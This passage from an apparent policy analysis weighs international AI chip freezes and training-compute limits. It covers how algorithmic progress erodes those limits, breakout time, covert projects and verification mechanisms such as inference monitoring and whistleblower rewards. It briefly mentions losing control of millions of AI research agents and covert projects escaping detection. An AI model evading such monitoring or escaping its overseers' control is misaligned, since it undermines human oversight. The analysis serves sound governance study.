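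A treaty would last longer, but might divide the world just as sharply. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country that joined agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a device in 1974. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, largely out of frustration that the five had not kept their promise on disarmament, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

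Despite this resentment, about 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of them never wanted a bomb and were glad that their neighbours promised not to build one. A chip quota would be harder to accept, because a country without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations, while a country without AI chips has to rent them or do without. The 1968 treaty also favoured China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. A chip freeze at existing holdings would put China much closer to India's position.

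*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that tries to avoid creating a permanent lower class of countries. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Any government could qualify by changing its laws, whereas the nuclear treaty recognises only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. But the proposal would also let the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. A certified country outside that alliance could buy chips but would have no part in the most powerful models, and China and many middle powers would mind that inequality most.

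## How long a freeze keeps its value, and how it ends

If every country kept exactly the chips it held on the baseline date, AI would still improve, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. A freeze on chips therefore weakens over time, and a limit on training runs does too, for the same reason. If researchers discover methods they can't use during a freeze, they will be able to use them as soon as it ends.

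### How quickly a limit loses its force

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft treaty would. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, then after three years the largest legal run can produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the ban began. If they cut it sixtyfold each year, the figure reaches 6 × 10^25 FLOP after one year. The table shows how much compute the largest legal run's model would have taken when the ban began, and how long it would be until such a run could match Grok 4.

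| Yearly progress | After 1 year | After 3 years | Until a legal run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 9 years |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^27 | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.5 years |

The parties could keep the limit equally strict by lowering it. But at tenfold progress it would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP after two years, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week. A cluster of that size is roughly the smallest that the draft's registration rules are meant to cover. Barnett expects compute controls to stop working altogether at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

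A freeze on chips also loses value over time, but it still slows progress. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve tenfold a year, the combined growth is fiftyfold, and holding the largest runs at their present size would leave only the tenfold part. A year's worth of progress would then take about 1.7 years. It would take 2.5 years if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.4 if they improve sixtyfold. A hardware freeze therefore slows progress most if methods improve slowly, but how fast they improve is very uncertain.

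### Why the estimates differ so widely

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

One reason is a lack of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly perfect scores on any given test, so few tests cover a long period. Some researchers choose a test score and plot over time the least compute any model had needed to reach it. They may have only a handful of models for each line, and one line implied progress of 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to all the data, which requires assumptions about how progress works. The Epoch AI author had assumed in an earlier paper that all companies have equally good methods at any one time.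 A critic argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Researchers are also measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis on MIRI's website of models from 2023 to 2025. It measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement. The weighted average across score levels was about sixtyfold and the median was sixteenfold. The author's overall estimate was twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200.

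Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because developers can train a small model on a stronger one's output, a technique called distillation. In an early example described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The faster rate is the relevant one for a limit far below the frontier, like MIRI's, because developers can learn from better models that already exist. The slower rate is a better guide for a limit near today's largest runs.

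The prices customers pay have also fallen quickly. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the median price of a given level of performance fell fortyfold a year. But these are prices for running models, and they also reflect cheaper chips and competition. They are more useful for estimating how much work a hidden cluster could do than how quickly a training limit loses its effect.

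### Would progress in methods slow down too?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a hardware freeze should also slow the search for better methods. Some evidence suggests the effect would be large. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from methods that help more in larger training runs. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from using a few old ones in larger training runs, and that part would stop when training runs stopped growing.

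However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. They also left out most of the gains from better data. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason models improved in a recent year when training compute hardly grew.

Many useful experiments are also small. In earlier work cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers also need big clusters, but they would still have those under a freeze at present levels. If the freeze slowed improvement in methods from tenfold to threefold a year, a year's worth of normal progress would take about 3.5 years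 instead of 1.7.

AI models that do research could cancel this benefit. Better methods let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which can then find still better methods. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the methods, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, called a software intelligence explosion. If efficiency less than doubles, the acceleration dies out. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. A hardware freeze alone might therefore fail to prevent a software intelligence explosion, the outcome its supporters fear most.

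### Restricting the research itself

Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would need some limits on research. Scher, who also led the work on the MIRI draft treaty, lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with such limits, but leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Eight would help find secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five check how declared chips are being used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, don't really verify anything. The table combines Scher's view of the main options with their likely costs.

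| Mechanism | Readiness | What it could reveal | Cost to privacy and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Ready | Secret projects with human staff | Small |
| Intelligence gathering | Ready | Hiring, chip rentals, secret sites | Spying on researchers and people close to them |
| Automated review of companies' code | Needs work | Forbidden experiments | Moderate, if inspectors see only the violations |
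| Review of training runs for new methods | Needs work | Secret discoveries in use on large clusters | Companies must submit all their training code |
| Monitoring of inference | Filters exist, but no proof that they cover everything | AI models doing forbidden research | Software reads users' questions and answers |
| Review before publication | Legal precedents exist | Forbidden results in papers | Delay and censorship |

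Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to find covert projects. He suggests modelling rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so watching them is feasible. Scher guesses, admittedly without much evidence, that criminal penalties would reduce research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

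Reviewing training runs is a useful addition because inspectors don't have to find the secret researchers. A small hidden team may discover a better method, but it needs a large cluster to get the full benefit. If the team uses a monitored cluster, reviewers can see that the code contains something new. The check fails if the team has a large hidden cluster.

All of these methods weaken once AI models can do the research by themselves. A covert project then needs chips but hardly any people, so there are few potential informants. Inspectors would have to monitor the models' work instead, on nearly every cluster that could run them. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials might block harmless research. Harmless research is most at risk if the ban is vague. A rule against "more efficient general-purpose training" could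 cover much of university computer science.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether AI research should be published. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted penalties for sharing advances, like those for sharing nuclear secrets. He argued that AI has progressed so fast because researchers give their discoveries away, as Google did when it published the Transformer. Plan A would instead make companies publish their methods. One of its authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another commenter also objected to secrecy, saying that if only the US and Chinese governments knew a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

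### Breakout time

In nuclear agreements, breakout time is usually how long a country needs to produce enough material for one bomb. For AI, it would be how long a party that abandons the deal needs to reach a forbidden capability. The deal gives useful protection only if breakout time is longer than other governments need to notice, agree on a response and carry it out.

Some people argue for a low ceiling on permitted models because a higher one leaves less time to react. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the compute of the best permitted one. A cheater with a fixed number of chips who improves its methods tenfold a year would need three years to build it. If the parties raise the ceiling tenfold, the gap shrinks to a factor of 100 and the cheater needs two years. Better permitted models may also speed up the cheater's research. If its methods then improve thirtyfold a year, it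 needs only about 16 months.

The direction of this argument seems right, but the numbers depend on where the danger begins and how fast methods improve, and both are uncertain. With Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year, the original three years could be anywhere from 1.8 to 10. The extra acceleration also occurs only if the cheater can use the permitted models for research. Monitoring could prevent that at declared sites, but a cheater who has copied the weights could run them elsewhere. A ceiling below existing models adds little protection if the owners of those models secretly keep them.

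The example also leaves out the chips a cheater already has. A government that openly quits can use its entire declared stock at once. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would need about nine days to do as much computing as Grok 4's training required. For an open breakout, the number of working chips therefore matters more than the legal training limit. Breakout could take less time under a low limit with a huge stock of chips than under a higher limit with most chips dismantled.

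### Would a secret project need a decade?

Plan A's estimate that a covert project would need more than ten years depends on the project having very little compute. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a member of the Plan A team said that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and roughly a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or become much weaker by then.

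If its methods improved tenfold a year, a project could make up a thirtyfold disadvantage in about a year and a half. At threefold a year, it would take three years. If the last year that separates the leading companies from superintelligence adds another fiftyfold increase, as in the earlier example, the total disadvantage is 1,500-fold. Making that up would take ten years only if the project's methods improved about twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

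So the estimate is believable only if the deal slows research drastically. Plan A's reliance on bigger computers is meant to help with this, but companies could still study forbidden methods and publish them. One reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The same reader noted that the team's median estimate of the compute China could divert was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times what the covert project has in the scenario. An author replied that the 1.5 million figure did not yet allow for detection.

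Other readers doubt the whole timetable, including for legal projects. One told Mowshowitz that nobody could run millions of expert-level AI agents for years without losing control of them. The Plan A member answered that open research would be heavily regulated, and that sudden breakthroughs needing little compute have been rare. The rarity of past breakthroughs is reasonable evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about millions of AI researchers.

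A covert project's chips would also wear out. Without smuggled replacements, the project would lose much of its hardware before the decade was over, so it would have to succeed early.

### Four ways a freeze can end

| Way out | Trigger | Unused methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date | Developers can use them all on one day | Everyone prepares for the date |
| Staged loosening | Verification tools pass tests | Developers adopt them in steps | Someone must judge the tests |
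| Permanent regime | A new agreement | They stay forbidden and keep accumulating | Limits must keep falling |
| Collapse | Withdrawal or cheating | The best-prepared country uses them first | Little or no warning |

A fixed expiry date limits how far a freeze can decay, and it puts pressure on negotiators, as the renewable six-month term did in the interim deal with Iran. But when the freeze expires, developers can apply all the progress in methods made during it at once. After a three-year halt with tenfold yearly progress, the first new training run could have 1,000 times the effective compute of the last old one, even on the same chips. The jump would probably be smaller because the halt would slow research. A fixed expiry is therefore much safer when the term is short.

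Loosening the freeze in stages avoids one big jump. The parties could raise the limit each time their monitoring equipment passed a test, such as catching 20 out of 20 attempts by a hired team to hide forbidden training. A system that catches only 80% of attempts would have about a 1% chance of passing. The test would still give little evidence about whether the equipment could catch tricks the hired team hadn't thought of. Plan A also loosens in steps, then pauses for about ten years with AI at the level of top human geniuses.

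If a permanent regime replaces the freeze, the unused methods remain a danger for as long as the regime lasts. Astral Codex Ten says that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, no deal between distrustful countries will work, since anyone could hide a few such machines. It also notes that arms control deals tend not to last. The only remaining treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

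Collapse is the most dangerous way for a freeze to end, and the danger increases as the stock of chips grows. Forethought calculates that compute under Plan A would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could then take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. A defector could also immediately adopt every published method that the deal had forbidden. A reader replied to Forethought that the speed-up is probably exaggerated, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips researchers have. Even if the speed-up were ten times smaller, governments would have little time to respond.

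Plan A's threat to destroy a defector's data centres may not prevent this. Forethought points out that carrying out the threat would destroy both countries' data centres and harm the lagging country most. It leans towards freezing hardware first and letting methods improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could add chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that better methods, unlike chips, can leak to covert projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but its argument about keeping options open is a good reason to start with hardware.

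### Who decides when the parties disagree

Every way of ending a freeze except collapse requires decisions on which the two sides may disagree. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no procedure for making them. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critique compares this to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis and contrasts it with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute rules are meant to limit how much raw power decides the outcome.

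The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. It said open research and mutual threats would still be better than no deal. The critic answered that governments won't sign without knowing how they would settle disputes. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts may disagree for weeks about whether a new training method is dangerous.

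A joint commission like the one in the Iran deal could hear complaints, but with the United States and China as equal members, it might deadlock. Negotiators often handle this by keeping the existing rules until both sides agree to change them. For AI, that default favours whoever wants faster progress, because a fixed limit becomes looser every year as methods improve. A safer default would lower the limit automatically, for example to a third of the previous year's level, unless both sides agreed that methods had improved more slowly. The two countries would then have to negotiate to loosen the freeze.
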